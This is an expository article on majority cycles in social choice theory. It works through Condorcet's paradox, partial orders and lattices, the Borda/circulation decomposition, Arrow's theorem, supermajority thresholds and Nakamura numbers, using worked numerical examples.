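# Cycles in Majority Preferences and the Partial Orders Used to Handle Them

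## Rankings, majority comparisons and partial orders

A majority cycle occurs when most members of a group prefer a first option to a second, most prefer the second to a third, and so on, until most prefer the last option to the first. This can happen even when every member has a consistent ranking of all the options. Majority cycles are a central topic in social choice theory, the study of how groups turn their members' votes, preferences or judgements into a collective decision. A legislature that votes on amendments two at a time may run into a cycle, and so may a developer who trains an AI system on comparisons from many people. Both usually want a single order from best to worst, but when there is a cycle, no such order can agree with every majority. One response is to use a partial order, which ranks some pairs of options and leaves the others unranked.

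Nicolas de Condorcet described majority cycles in 1785, in an essay on the probability of majority decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* credits an earlier writer, the medieval Ramon Llull, with proposing voting on pairs. Condorcet's essay had few readers. The mathematician Joseph Bertrand found it unreadable, according to Monjardet (2005), in *Social choice theory and the "Centre de Mathématique Sociale"*, and the historian of probability Isaac Todhunter read it but missed the significance of the passages on contradictory majorities.

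The subject revived around 1950. The economist Duncan Black published a paper on group decisions in 1948, and the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining individual rankings into a collective one meets five plausible conditions. In *Theories of the General Interest and the Logical Problem of Aggregation* (1952), the French mathematician Georges-Théodule Guilbaud returned to Condorcet's text and named the phenomenon the *effet Condorcet*. Monjardet remarks in *Liminary on Guilbaud's 1952 paper* that English-speaking authors cited the paper mainly for a single formula about how often cycles occur. They usually call the phenomenon the "Condorcet paradox" or the "paradox of voting". Monjardet prefers "effect", arguing that something unavoidable is not really paradoxical.

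### Rankings and pairwise majorities

A *ranking* is one person's strict order of all the options from best to worst, and a *profile* is the collection of everyone's rankings. Option x *beats* option y if more people rank x above y than y above x. The *majority relation* is the set of all such results. The *margin* of x over y is the number of people who rank x above y minus the number who rank y above x. Because rankings are strict, no pair can tie when the number of people is odd, so one option in every pair beats the other.

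Suppose that 19 people are choosing among A, B and C. Eight rank them B, C, A, six rank them C, A, B, and five rank them A, B, C. To compare B with C, we count the people who rank each above the other. The groups of eight and five rank B above C, so B is preferred by 13 people to 6. The other two pairs work the same way.

| Comparison | People in favour | People against | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
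| B over C | 8 + 5 = 13 | 6 | 7 |
| C over A | 8 + 6 = 14 | 5 | 9 |
| A over B | 6 + 5 = 11 | 8 | 3 |

A drawing makes the result easier to see. Each option becomes a point, and an arrow runs from the winner of each pair to the loser (some authors point their arrows the other way). For the 19 voters the arrows form a loop:

B → C → A → B

This drawing is the majority graph. *Split Cycle* (2020), a paper on the voting method of that name, calls it a margin graph if each arrow is also labeled with its margin. A graph with exactly one arrow between every two points is called a *tournament* because it could also record the results of matches in which everyone plays everyone else and there are no draws.

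A *chain* is a sequence of different options in which each beats the next, and its length is the number of links. B, C, A is a chain of length two. A *cycle* is a chain whose last option beats its first. B, C, A is also a cycle, because A beats B. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, counts the link from last to first in a cycle's length, so this cycle has length three. No shorter cycle is possible, since two options cannot each beat the other. *The River Method* (2025) defines the strength of a cycle as the smallest margin on it, which here is the 3 by which A beats B.

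A relation is *transitive* if, whenever it puts one option above a second and the second above a third, it also puts the first above the third. Each of the 19 rankings is transitive, but the majority relation is not. B beats C and C beats A, so transitivity would require B to beat A, but 11 of the 19 people prefer A to B.

A *Condorcet winner* is an option that beats every other option by majority. The 19-voter example has none, because each of the three options loses once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a looser definition that also allows ties with some rivals, but the two definitions agree when ties are impossible. A Condorcet winner can exist even when the options it beats form a cycle. Miller gives a three-person profile where this happens. It also happens if we add a fourth option, D, to the 19-voter example and every voter ranks it second. D then beats A by 14 to 5, B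 by 11 to 8 and C by 13 to 6, although nobody ranks it first, and A, B and C still form a cycle.

The other running example has three people and four options. One person ranks them x, y, z, w, another y, z, w, x, and the last z, w, x, y. Miller uses the same profile, with v in place of w. The counts are:

| Comparison | People in favour | People against |
|---|---|---|
| x over y | 2 | 1 |
| y over z | 2 | 1 |
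| z over w | 3 | 0 |
| w over x | 2 | 1 |
| z over x | 2 | 1 |
| y over w | 2 | 1 |

The first four rows form a cycle through all the options, x → y → z → w → x. The cycle includes w even though all three people prefer z to w.

Miller explains McGarvey's 1953 theorem that every tournament is the majority graph of some profile. For each arrow from x to y, the proof adds two voters who both rank x above y and disagree about every other pair. One ranks x and y first, followed by the remaining options in some order. The other ranks the remaining options first, in the reverse order, followed by x and y. Their votes cancel on every pair except x and y, so once each arrow has its two voters, the majority relation matches the tournament. With m options this takes m(m − 1) voters, so six are enough for a cycle on three options. The theorem establishes only that a pattern is possible, not how common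 it is.

### Ties and unranked pairs

A group may put neither of two options above the other because it judges them equal, which is a tie, or because it has no verdict, which leaves the pair unranked. The usual way to distinguish these cases is to start from the relation "at least as good as". Two options tie if each is at least as good as the other, and they are unranked if neither is. An option x is strictly better than y if x is at least as good as y but y is not at least as good as x.

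*Preference Reasoning in Matching Procedures* (2017) points out that a tie is more constraining than an unranked pair, because a tie is positive information and an unranked pair reflects a lack of it. If A ties with B, and B is above C, then A must be above C. If A and B are unranked and B is above C, then A may be above C or unranked against it. C cannot be above A or tied with it, since transitivity would then put B above A. Ties are also transitive, so if A ties with B and B with C, then A ties with C. *Arrovian juntas*, a paper on collective orders that may be incomplete, notes that this does not hold in general for unranked pairs. A group may have no view on A against C and none on C against B, and still place A above B.

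This difference yields a test, which philosophers call the small improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with Joseph Raz's example of a person who can become either a lawyer or a clarinettist and finds neither career better. If the careers were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would have to be better than the musical one. Raz rejected that conclusion, so the careers were not equal. Similarly, suppose a committee finds neither of two building sites better. If the owner of one site lowers the price slightly and the committee still finds neither better, the sites were not tied.

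Some philosophers reject this argument, replying that one career is better or the two are equal, and the person does not know which. John Broome and others attribute such cases to vagueness in the word "better". Ruth Chang thinks that the careers may stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". The mathematics of orders does not depend on who is right, because an unranked pair is simply one that the relation omits in both directions.

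Pairs can also be unranked for different reasons, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) sorts these by whether and how the gap could be closed. Sometimes the person has a definite preference that more reflection would uncover. Sometimes the gap could close in several ways, and nothing yet determines which. Sometimes it cannot close, as perhaps for someone who has to say whether the loss of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. The entry also describes a case that looks like a tie but causes problems if treated as one. Each of a thousand cups of coffee has one more grain of sugar than the cup before, and nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups. If neighbouring cups were therefore tied, the first and last cups would be tied too, but they plainly taste different.

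It is hard to tell from behaviour whether someone regards two options as equal or has not decided between them. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) addresses this problem. One reason for the difficulty is that people often have to choose before they have made up their minds, which Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, calls "decisional inescapability". Similarly, a two-to-two vote does not show whether a group regards the options as equal or has failed to decide.

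### Partial orders, preorders and lattices

A *partial order* is a transitive order without cycles or ties that may leave some pairs unranked. For example, a partial order of three options might place A and B above C without ranking A against B. A full ranking is a partial order that ranks every pair.

The most cautious way to get a partial order from a profile is to rank one option above another only when everyone does. This is the *unanimity order*, which economists call the Pareto order. It is always transitive: if everyone places x above y and y above z, then everyone places x above z. But it may rank very few pairs. For the three voters, it ranks z above w and leaves the other five pairs unranked. For the 19 voters, it ranks nothing, because in every pair each option is preferred by at least five people. Nishimura and Ok (2018) observe in *Preference Structures* that, of the two most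 standard relations for describing a group's preferences, the Pareto order is incomplete and majority rule is not transitive.

A majority relation without cycles can also be extended to a partial order, though this may require adding some comparisons. Suppose that two people rank A, B, C, one ranks B, C, A and one ranks C, A, B. Then A beats B by 3 to 1 and B beats C by 3 to 1, while A and C tie 2 to 2. The relation has no cycle, but it is not transitive because A does not beat C. It becomes transitive if we place one option above another whenever a chain of majority wins leads from the first to the second, which here adds A above C.

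Atkinson, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *The Strong Maximum Circulation Algorithm*, apply this rule to what they call a vote graph. This graph has an arrow from i to j if at least one voter prefers i to j, labelled with the number of such voters. In the 19-voter example, the vote graph has six arrows, two for each pair, while the majority graph has three. If a vote graph has no cycles, the paths through it give the smallest partial order consistent with the votes. If it has cycles, the rule would place each option on a cycle above itself, so some arrows must be removed before the rule can be applied.

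A *preorder* is a transitive "at least as good as" relation in which each option is at least as good as itself. It may contain both ties and unranked pairs. For example, A and B may tie while C is unranked against both. C could not be above A and unranked against B, because transitivity implies that any option above A is also above every option that ties with A. A partial order written in this form is a preorder in which no two different options are each at least as good as the other.

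A *lattice* is an ordered set in which any two elements have a least upper bound, their *join*, and a greatest lower bound, their *meet*. The ranking A above B above C is a lattice. The join of B and C is B, the lowest element that is at least as high as both, and their meet is C. If A is above both B and C, but B and C are not ranked against each other, the order is not a lattice. B and C have a join, A, but no meet, because nothing lies below both. Adding a fourth option below B and C would make the order a lattice.

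The elements of a lattice can be whole preferences rather than single options. In *Network Preference Dynamics using Lattice Theory*, Riess, Henselman-Petrusek and colleagues (2023) take all the preorders on a fixed set of options and place one below another if the second contains every "at least as good as" judgement in the first. They prove that this ordering is a lattice. The meet of two preferences consists of the judgements they share. The join consists of all the judgements in either preference, plus any others that transitivity requires.

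In the 19-voter example, the rankings A, B, C and B, C, A agree only that B is above C, so their meet places B above C and leaves A unranked against both. Their join pools the judgements from both rankings. The first ranking has A at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, and the second has C at least as good as A. Together these form a loop, so by transitivity all three are tied.

Once the remaining ranking, C, A, B, is added, the rankings no longer agree on any pair of options, so their meet is the lowest element of the lattice. Riess and colleagues interpret this element as the preference of an agent that has not compared any options. The join is still the highest element, which they interpret as the preference of an agent that is indifferent among all of them. The majority relation of the 19 voters is not transitive, so it is not in this lattice.

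## Why majorities can contradict each other

### A different majority on each link

A group can contradict itself although none of its members does, because different people make up the majority on each link of a cycle. In the 19-voter example the loop is B → C → A → B, and the three groups of voters divide on it like this:

| Link | 8 people: B, C, A | 6 people: C, A, B | 5 people: A, B, C | In favour |
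|---|---|---|---|---|
| B over C | for | against | for | 13 |
| C over A | for | for | against | 14 |
| A over B | against | for | for | 11 |

Each group accepts two links of the cycle and rejects the third. No one can accept every link of a cycle, because those preferences would not form a consistent ranking.

Thirteen people prefer B to C and 14 prefer C to A, but only eight hold both preferences. Those eight also prefer B to A, as consistency requires, but the other 11 outnumber them and prefer A to B. The three-voter example works the same way. Its loop is x → y → z → w → x, and each voter accepts three of the four links. The first voter rejects w over x, the second rejects x over y, and the third rejects y over z.

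Schwartz's *Cycles and Social Choice* points out that such a cycle is possible with three voters, or with five or more. Suppose the voters are divided into three groups, each smaller than half, with the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Any two groups together form a majority, so majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Four voters cannot form a cycle this way because one group would have two members, and the other two voters could only tie with them. With 19 voters, any division works as long as no group has more than nine.

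### Scores and circulation

The same cycle can be described by its margins, which also show how close a group without a cycle is to having one. *The voters' paradox, spin, and the Borda count* (Zwicker, 1991) splits the margins among three options into two parts. One part is the same size at every step around the loop, and the other comes from giving each option a score.

We find the circulating part by adding the margins around the loop and dividing by three. In the 19-voter example the margins are 7, 9 and 3. Their sum, which Zwicker calls the *spin*, is 19, so the circulating part is 19/3 on each link. Subtracting it leaves 2/3, 8/3 and −10/3. These remainders sum to zero, so we can write each as a difference between two scores. The scores are 4/3 for B, 2/3 for C and −2 for A.

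| Link | Margin | Circulating part | Difference in scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over C | 7 | 19/3 | 4/3 − 2/3 = 2/3 |
| C over A | 9 | 19/3 | 2/3 − (−2) = 8/3 |
| A over B | 3 | 19/3 | −2 − 4/3 = −10/3 |

These are Borda scores on a different scale. An option's *Borda score* is the number of options placed below it, summed over all rankings. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed ranking candidates by these totals. Eight people place two options below B and five place one below it, so B scores 8 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 21. C scores 20 and A scores 16. Subtracting the average, 19, from each score and multiplying by 2/3 gives 4/3 for B, 2/3 for C and −2 for A.

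The scores and the circulation both favour B over C and C over A, but they conflict on A and B. The scores favour B over A by 10/3, while the circulation favours A over B by 19/3. Because the circulation's margin is larger, A beats B by 3, which completes the cycle.

Suppose one person who ranks C, A, B and one who ranks A, B, C both switch to B, C, A. The groups now have ten, five and four members. The spin is still 19, because each of these three rankings contributes 1 to it, but B's lead over A in the scores has grown to 22/3. That is more than 19/3, so B beats A by 1 and the majority relation becomes the ranking B, C, A. A switch to one of the other three rankings, such as B, A, C, would also reduce the spin, because each of those contributes −1.

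*Connecting Arrow's Theorem* states the condition for three options in general terms.

*Connecting Arrow's Theorem, voting theory, and the traveling salesperson problem* (2022) shows that if the circulation runs down the order of the scores and then back from the bottom option to the top, as it does here, a cycle appears as soon as the circulation exceeds the gap in scores between top and bottom. Circulation in the opposite direction must exceed both of the smaller gaps between neighbouring options to produce a cycle.

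In an example from Schwartz, with the candidates renamed, the circulating part overcomes only one of the two score leads it opposes. Three people rank C, B, A and two rank B, A, C. The scores are again 4/3 for B, 2/3 for C and −2 for A, but the circulating part is now 5/3 and runs B → A → C → B. This is enough to reverse B's lead of 2/3 over C, but not C's lead of 8/3 over A. The majority relation therefore has no cycle, but the circulation changes the ranking from the Borda order B, C, A to C, B, A.

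Zwicker (2018), in *Cycles and Intractability in a Large Class of Aggregation Rules*, calls a cycle "hidden" when the scores outweigh it and "overt" when it appears in the majority relation. Hidden cycles also affect computation. One problem is to sort options into three or more ranked tiers so that the total margin of higher-tier options over lower-tier ones is as large as possible. A fast algorithm exists if there is no circulating part. In general the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case quickly, even when the majority relation is transitive.

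The split works for any number of options, and there is only one way to make it. With m options, we add up each option's margins against all the others, counting defeats as negative, and divide by m to get its score. Whatever the score differences leave over is the circulating part. It need not be the same on every pair, but the amounts flowing into and out of each option balance. In the three-voter example the scores are 3/4 for z, 1/4 for y, −1/4 for x and −3/4 for w:

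| Comparison | Margin | Difference in scores | Circulating part |
|---|---|---|---|
| x over y | 1 | −1/2 | 3/2 |
| y over z | 1 | −1/2 | 3/2 |
| z over w | 3 | 3/2 | 3/2 |
| w over x | 1 | −1/2 | 3/2 |
| z over x | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| y over w | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Here the circulating part is a single loop through all four options, but in other profiles it may be a sum of several overlapping loops. Electrical engineers use the same mathematics to analyse currents in circuits. H. P. Young first applied it to votes in 1974, in a study of Borda's method. Some AI models of human preferences learn the two parts separately.

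### What the two parts mean

Zwicker (1991) argues that each person's ranking already contains a cyclic part, from which a majority cycle can form. A single ranking B, C, A gives margins of 1 for B over C, 1 for C over A and −1 for A over B. These sum to 1, so the ranking has a circulating part of 1/3 on each link. The scores always outweigh this part, so no individual ranking is cyclic. Zwicker calls each vote "a cycle hidden by a mask", where the mask is the scores. When votes are combined, the scores may cancel while the circulating parts add up. In the 19-voter example, all 19 circulating parts run in the same direction and the scores largely cancel.

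A single ranking has a circulating part because of the way pairwise voting counts it, not because someone who ranks B, C, A has any inclination to prefer A to B. That ranking adds one vote for B over A and one for B over C, although C stands between B and A. Scores with equal steps would make the gap between B and A twice as large as the gap between neighbours. The circulating part accounts for the difference between those unequal gaps and the equal votes.

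The mathematician Saari, in *From Arrow's Theorem to "Dark Matter"*, attributes all the problems of pairwise comparison to arrangements he calls ranking wheels. The rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B form one wheel. Each option comes first once, second once and last once, so Saari considers a complete tie the natural outcome, but pairwise voting produces a cycle. The 19-voter example contains five wheels, which together add 5 to each margin on the loop. Removing them leaves three voters who rank B, C, A and one who ranks C, A, B. Majority voting among these four gives the order B, C, A, which is also the Borda order.

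On Saari's view, the scores express what the group prefers and the circulating part is a distortion. Schwartz's five voters are a difficult case for this view because three of them rank C first, yet B has the highest Borda score. Someone who thinks a majority's favourite should win will not regard the circulation that puts C ahead as a distortion. Separating the two parts mathematically does not show that a group should ignore one of them.

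### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting is only one way to combine rankings, so another method might seem likely to avoid the problem. Arrow's theorem limits that hope. It concerns methods for at least two people and at least three options, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives its five conditions in their now standard form:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the method produces a result for every possible combination of individual rankings, including rankings with ties.
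- *Social ordering*: the result is always a transitive order that covers every pair. It may contain ties but never a cycle.
- *Weak Pareto*, or unanimity: if everyone prefers x to y, the result places x above y.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no person whose strict preferences the result follows in every case, whatever the others prefer.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the result for x against y depends only on how each person compares x with y.

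Arrow proved that no method meets all five conditions. Theorists have since studied weaker versions of the conditions, including some that let the collective order leave pairs unranked. Majority voting meets every condition except social ordering. Ranking options by their Borda scores meets every condition except independence. In the 19-voter example, B scores 21 and A scores 16. If the eight people who rank B, C, A move C to last place, A's score rises to 24 while B's stays at 21. A then ranks above B, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

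Independence is attractive because it prevents such reversals, but a method that meets it must settle each pair separately, which discards the information that individuals are consistent. When the method compares C with A, it cannot use the fact that eight of the people who prefer C to A also prefer B to C. Saari, in *Connecting and Resolving Sen's and Arrow's Theorems*, argues that these methods therefore cannot distinguish people with transitive preferences from people with cyclic ones.

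In a different group of 19 people, eleven have circular preferences themselves, with B over C, C over A and A over B. Two rank the options B, A, C; three rank them C, B, A; and three have the reverse circular preferences. The counts are the same as in the original example: 13 to 6 for B over C, 14 to 5 for C over A and 11 to 8 for A over B. Pairwise majority voting therefore has to give both groups the same result, even though a majority of the second group accepts the whole cycle and nobody in the original group does.

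Saari concludes that a group that wants a transitive result should use a method that takes account of transitive preferences. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Arrow impossibility theorem*, an entry based on an article by Saari, proposes a weaker form of independence, under which the result for two options may also depend on how many others each person places between them. The Borda count meets this condition, along with unrestricted domain and unanimity, and always gives a transitive result. The drawback is that adding or removing a minor candidate can change the order of the main ones, because it can change how many options people place between them.

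### Cycles through every option

*From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow* (D'Antoni, 2024) proves that any method meeting the conditions other than social ordering produces an intransitive result for some profile of strict rankings. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson and Prokopenko, 2025) extends the proof to rankings with ties and also proves that some profile leads to a cycle through all the options.

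They prove this by contradiction, assuming that a method meets the other four conditions and never produces such a cycle. They first show that the method must treat every pair of options the same way and cannot return a tie on a pair if no individual is indifferent. They also show that anyone who can prevail on a single pair against everybody else must be a dictator.

A group is *winning* if its members get their way whenever they all prefer one option to another and everyone else prefers the reverse. Take a winning group that contains no smaller winning group. It must have at least two members, since a single member would be a dictator. Divide it into two parts, P and Q, and let R be everyone else. Suppose P ranks the options A, B, C, Q ranks them C, A, B, and R ranks them B, C, A.

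P and Q together form a winning group of the smallest possible size, so neither wins alone. Both prefer A to B, so A ranks above B. Only Q prefers C to B, so B ranks above C. Only P prefers A to C, so C ranks above A, which completes a cycle. Under majority rule with 19 people, the smallest winning groups have ten members, so P and Q could have five each and R the other nine.

To include a fourth option, let P rank A, B, C, D, let Q rank D, A, C, B, and let R rank B, C, D, A. The same reasoning gives A → B → C → D → A, and Livson and Prokopenko's construction extends to any number of options. They emphasise that a cycle through every option leaves no global ranking information, so no option can count as first, second or last. When only three of four options form a cycle, the fourth may still rank above all three.

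This conclusion needs a qualification, because Livson and Prokopenko count a loop as a cycle if at least one of its links is strict, even if the others are ties. Schwartz stresses that Arrow's conditions do not by themselves imply a cycle of strict preferences. For example, a method could rank one option above another when every voter does and declare a tie otherwise. This method meets all of Arrow's conditions except social ordering. In the three-voter example, it ranks z above w and ties every other pair. The loop of z above w, w tied with x, x tied with y and y tied with z is a cycle in Livson and Prokopenko's sense. But none of these options is part of a loop of strict preferences, and the judgement that z is better than w stands.

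### Whether a cycle is a defect

The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow, by requiring a social ordering, had applied to groups a standard of rationality that belongs to individuals. Livson, Pritam and Prokopenko (2026), in *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox*, note that a cycle is contradictory only if the relation is assumed to be transitive. The rules of rock-paper-scissors, for example, are consistent even though rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock.

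Schwartz goes further and denies that cycles are "maladies to be solved or cured". He treats them as facts that help explain politics, including why the order of votes in a legislature matters and why political parties exist. The 19-voter example supports at least his claim that cycles don't need curing, because all three majority results accurately reflect what people prefer.

But a group often has to choose something, and in a cycle, a majority prefers another option to whatever the group chooses. If the 19 people choose B, 11 of them prefer A. If they choose A, 14 prefer C, and if they choose C, 13 prefer B. Arrow made a related argument in the second edition of his book, in reply to Buchanan. He defended transitivity because it makes a group's choice independent of the path taken to reach it. Charles Plott later worked out this idea and found that path independence requires strict preferences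 to be transitive but not ties, which is somewhat weaker than Arrow's condition.

A cycle among strict preferences fails even this weaker test. Suppose that the 19 people vote on two options and then put the winner against the third. They may vote sincerely, or they may look ahead to the second vote:

| First vote | Third option | Winner if people vote sincerely | Winner if people look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
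| B against C | A | A | C |
| C against A | B | B | A |
| A against B | C | C | B |

With sincere voting, the option that enters last always wins. In the first row, B beats C and then loses to A. People who look ahead know that B would lose to A in the second vote, while C would beat A. The first vote is in effect a choice between A and C, and C wins it by 14 to 5. The eight people whose favourite is B vote for C, because if B won the first vote, A would win the second, and they like A least. Whether or not people look ahead, each option wins under one of the three orders, so a chair who knows the rankings and how people will vote can decide the outcome by choosing the order.

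## How the length of a chain of majorities affects whether it closes into a cycle

If B beats C and C beats A, B may still lose to A. But the sizes of those two majorities limit how badly B can lose, and that limit loosens as the chain gets longer.

### How support weakens along a chain

In the 19-voter example, six voters reject the link from B to C and five reject the link from C to A. That leaves at least 19 − 6 − 5 = 8 voters who accept both links and so rank B above A.

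The same count works for a chain of any length. Anyone who accepts every link ranks the first option above the last. If r₁, r₂, …, rₖ are the shares of people who reject each of the k links, the people who reject at least one link make up at most the sum of these shares. So:

share ranking the first option above the last ≥ 1 − (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ)

The 19 voters meet this bound exactly, because nobody rejects both links and everyone who rejects one of them ranks A above B. In other groups, the share who prefer B to A can be much higher than the bound. Suppose 40% of voters rank C, B, A, 40% rank B, A, C, and 20% rank B, C, A. The links from B to C and from C to A each have 60% support, so the bound guarantees only that 20% prefer B to A, but all of the voters do. Therefore, how often chains close depends on how rankings are distributed as well as on the size of the majorities.

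If every link has the same support s, the bound becomes 1 − k(1 − s). This is more than half only if s is greater than 1 − 1/(2k).

| Links in the chain | Support each link needs to guarantee that the first option beats the last |
|---|---|
| 1 | more than 1/2 |
| 2 | more than 3/4 |
| 3 | more than 5/6 |
| 5 | more than 9/10 |
| 10 | more than 19/20 |

No lower threshold would be enough. Suppose half the people rank the options in the order of the chain, and the other half are divided into k equal groups. Each group starts its ranking at a different option after the first, follows the chain to its end, and then lists the options it skipped, in chain order. Each group therefore rejects a different link and ranks the last option above the first. Every link then has support of exactly 1 − 1/(2k), and the first and last options tie. With two links, this is the four-person example from the first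 section, in which A beats B and B beats C by 3 to 1 but A and C tie.

When the links differ in strength, the guarantee depends on the sum of the percentages of people who reject each link. If 2% of people reject each of twenty links, the chain gives the same guarantee as one link that 40% reject. Some voting methods, such as Schulze's, instead measure a chain by its weakest link.

### How strong a cycle can be

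A cycle through k options has k links. Nobody can accept all of them, so each person accepts at most k − 1, and the average support for a link is at most (k − 1)/k. The weakest link therefore has at most that much support. This is the chain bound in another form, since anyone who accepts the link from the last option back to the first must reject one of the others.

In the 19-voter example, every voter accepts two of the three links, the maximum possible. The average support is therefore 12⅔ voters per link, and the weakest link has 11. A single link can be much stronger than the average, as the unanimous link from z to w is in the three-voter example.

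The weakest link can have at most two-thirds support in a cycle of three options, three-quarters in a cycle of four and nine-tenths in a cycle of ten. MacIver (2017) points out in *How likely are Condorcet cycles in supermajorities?* that rotated rankings reach these limits. For example, ten equal groups of people can rank ten options, numbered 1 to 10. The first group ranks them from 1 to 10, the second ranks them from 2 to 10 and then 1, and so on. Only the group that starts with option 2 prefers it to option 1, so option 1 beats option 2 with 90% support. Every other link also has 90% support, including the one from 10 back to 1.

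An option's support falls by ten percentage points with each further step along this cycle. Option 1 has 80% support against option 3, 50% against option 6 and only 10% against option 10. The tie with option 6 comes after five links with 90% support each, which is the length at which the guarantee in the table ends.

### Supermajority thresholds

A group can use the cycle bound to construct a partial order. With m options, it keeps a link only if more than (m − 1)/m of the people support it. These links cannot form a cycle. The group then adds the comparisons that chains of these links imply. The strictest threshold, 100%, gives the unanimity order.

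With three options and 19 people, more than two-thirds means at least 13 people. Raising the requirement further removes more links:

| People required | Links kept | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | B over C, C over A | B above C above A |
| 14 | C over A | C above A, with B unranked against both |
| 15 or more | none | all three options unranked |

A weakness of this method is that it can add comparisons that a majority opposes. In the first row, the group ranks B above A because a chain leads from B to A, but 11 of the 19 people prefer A to B. The cycle bound prevents cycles but does not ensure that a majority supports every added comparison. The chain bound does ensure this, but it requires more than three-quarters support on each link, or at least 15 of the 19 people, and no link in this example has that much.

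Most supermajority rules in practice are asymmetrical. Miller's example is a two-thirds rule that keeps the status quo when a proposal falls short. Goodin and List (2003), in *Special Majorities Rationalized*, argue that the common complaints of arbitrariness and bias towards the status quo apply only to asymmetrical supermajority rules. A symmetrical rule treats both options alike, but it often gives no verdict, which is also a drawback of the partial orders in the table.

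In 1979 the game theorist Kenjiro Nakamura extended the analysis to rules under which some people have more power than others, again using winning groups, whose members get their way if they all agree. The *Nakamura number* of a rule is the smallest number of winning groups with no member common to all of them. *Bounds for the Nakamura number* (Freixas and Kurz, 2017) gives an example with five people, any three of whom form a winning group. Any two winning groups share at least one person, but nobody belongs to all three of the groups {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {1, 2, 4, 5}, so the Nakamura number is three.

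*Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity* (2011) restates Nakamura's theorem that a rule can never produce a cycle if and only if there are fewer options than the rule's Nakamura number. Each link in a cycle has a winning group behind it. These groups cannot all share a member, because that person's own preferences would then form a cycle. So the cycle must have at least as many links as the Nakamura number.

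Conversely, we can take a smallest collection of winning groups with no common member, arrange the same number of options in a loop, and assign one group to each link. No one belongs to every group, so we can give each person a ranking that follows the loop and disagrees only with the link of a group they are not in. Every member of a group then agrees with its link, and since each group is winning, the links form a cycle. Any remaining options can go at the bottom of every ranking.

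If a comparison needs the support of q out of n people, each winning group may leave out up to n − q of them. It therefore takes at least n/(n − q) groups to leave out everybody, and the Nakamura number is this fraction rounded up. Freixas and Kurz credit the formula to the economist Bezalel Peleg and to Ferejohn and Grether (1974), in *On a class of rational social decision procedures*. For 19 people it gives:

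| People required | Nakamura number | Most options for which a cycle is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 13 | 4 | 3 |
| 15 | 5 | 4 |
| 17 | 10 | 9 |
| 18 | 19 | 18 |
| 19 | infinite | any number |

The Nakamura number in the last row is infinite because unanimity gives everyone a veto. Freixas and Kurz show that the number is infinite exactly when at least one person has a veto, meaning that they belong to every winning group. The collective order cannot contradict that person's ranking, so it cannot contain a cycle. If nobody has a veto, we can choose a winning group without the first person, another without the second, and so on. These groups have no common member, so the Nakamura number is at most the number of people. Any rule without a veto can therefore produce a cycle if there are enough options.

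*A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) applies similar rules to a single consumer, treated as several selves who vote. It notes that rules with a large Nakamura number typically leave some pairs unranked and may still produce cycles.

### Cycles of three options

When no pair is tied, every cycle of more than three options includes three options that form a cycle themselves. Take a cycle that starts a → b → c and continues through at least one more option before returning to a. If c beats a, then a → b → c → a is a cycle of three. If a beats c, skipping b leaves a cycle with one option fewer. Repeating this step eventually produces a cycle of three.

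In the three-voter example, the long cycle is x → y → z → w → x. Since z beats x, there is also a three-option cycle, x → y → z → x. Since y beats w, skipping z gives another, y → w → x → y.

Checking every set of three options is therefore enough to tell whether a majority relation has any cycles. With ten options, there are 120 such sets. Miller also gives the stronger result that if a cycle runs through all m options, there are cycles of every length from three to m.

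Ties break the argument, because there may be no arrow between a and c in either direction. Suppose four people rank four options as follows:

- A, B, C, D
- B, C, D, A
- C, D, A, B
- D, A, B, C

Suppose four people rank four options as ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, each from best to worst. Then A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each by 3 to 1, while A ties with C and B ties with D, both by 2 to 2. Every set of three options includes one of these tied pairs, so the only cycle is the one through all four. The Nakamura number also rules out a cycle of three, because a majority of four people is three and the number is therefore 4/(4 − 3) = 4.

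A supermajority rule has the same effect as ties, since it leaves unranked every pair in which neither option reaches the threshold. In the ten-option example, a rule requiring 90% support keeps only the ten links of the cycle. These links contain no shorter cycle, so someone who checked only sets of three options would miss the full cycle.

### Chains across a space of policies

Policies often vary by degree in several respects at once, such as spending on schools and spending on roads. Political scientists represent such policies as points in a space with one dimension for each respect. In the simplest version, each person has an ideal point and prefers whichever of two policies is closer to it.

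Suppose three people have ideal points at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each two units from its centre. The current policy, z, is at the centre. Draw the line through two of the ideal points and imagine z reflected in it. The mirror image is exactly as far from those two people as z is, so a policy just short of the mirror image is slightly closer to both. They prefer it to z, even though it is much further from the third person. Repeating this with a different pair each time gives three more policies, y, x and w:

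| Policy | Distance from first voter | Distance from second voter | Distance from third voter | Who prefers it to the policy above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | |
| y | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | first and second |
| x | 2.0 | 5.3 | 4.0 | first and third |
| w | 7.2 | 5.3 | 4.0 | second and third |

Where two distances in a column look equal, the lower row is slightly closer. Each vote gives two people a tiny gain and the third a large loss. After three votes, all three people are worse off than at the start. They rank the policies x, y, z, w; y, z, w, x; and z, w, x, y, as in the three-voter example.

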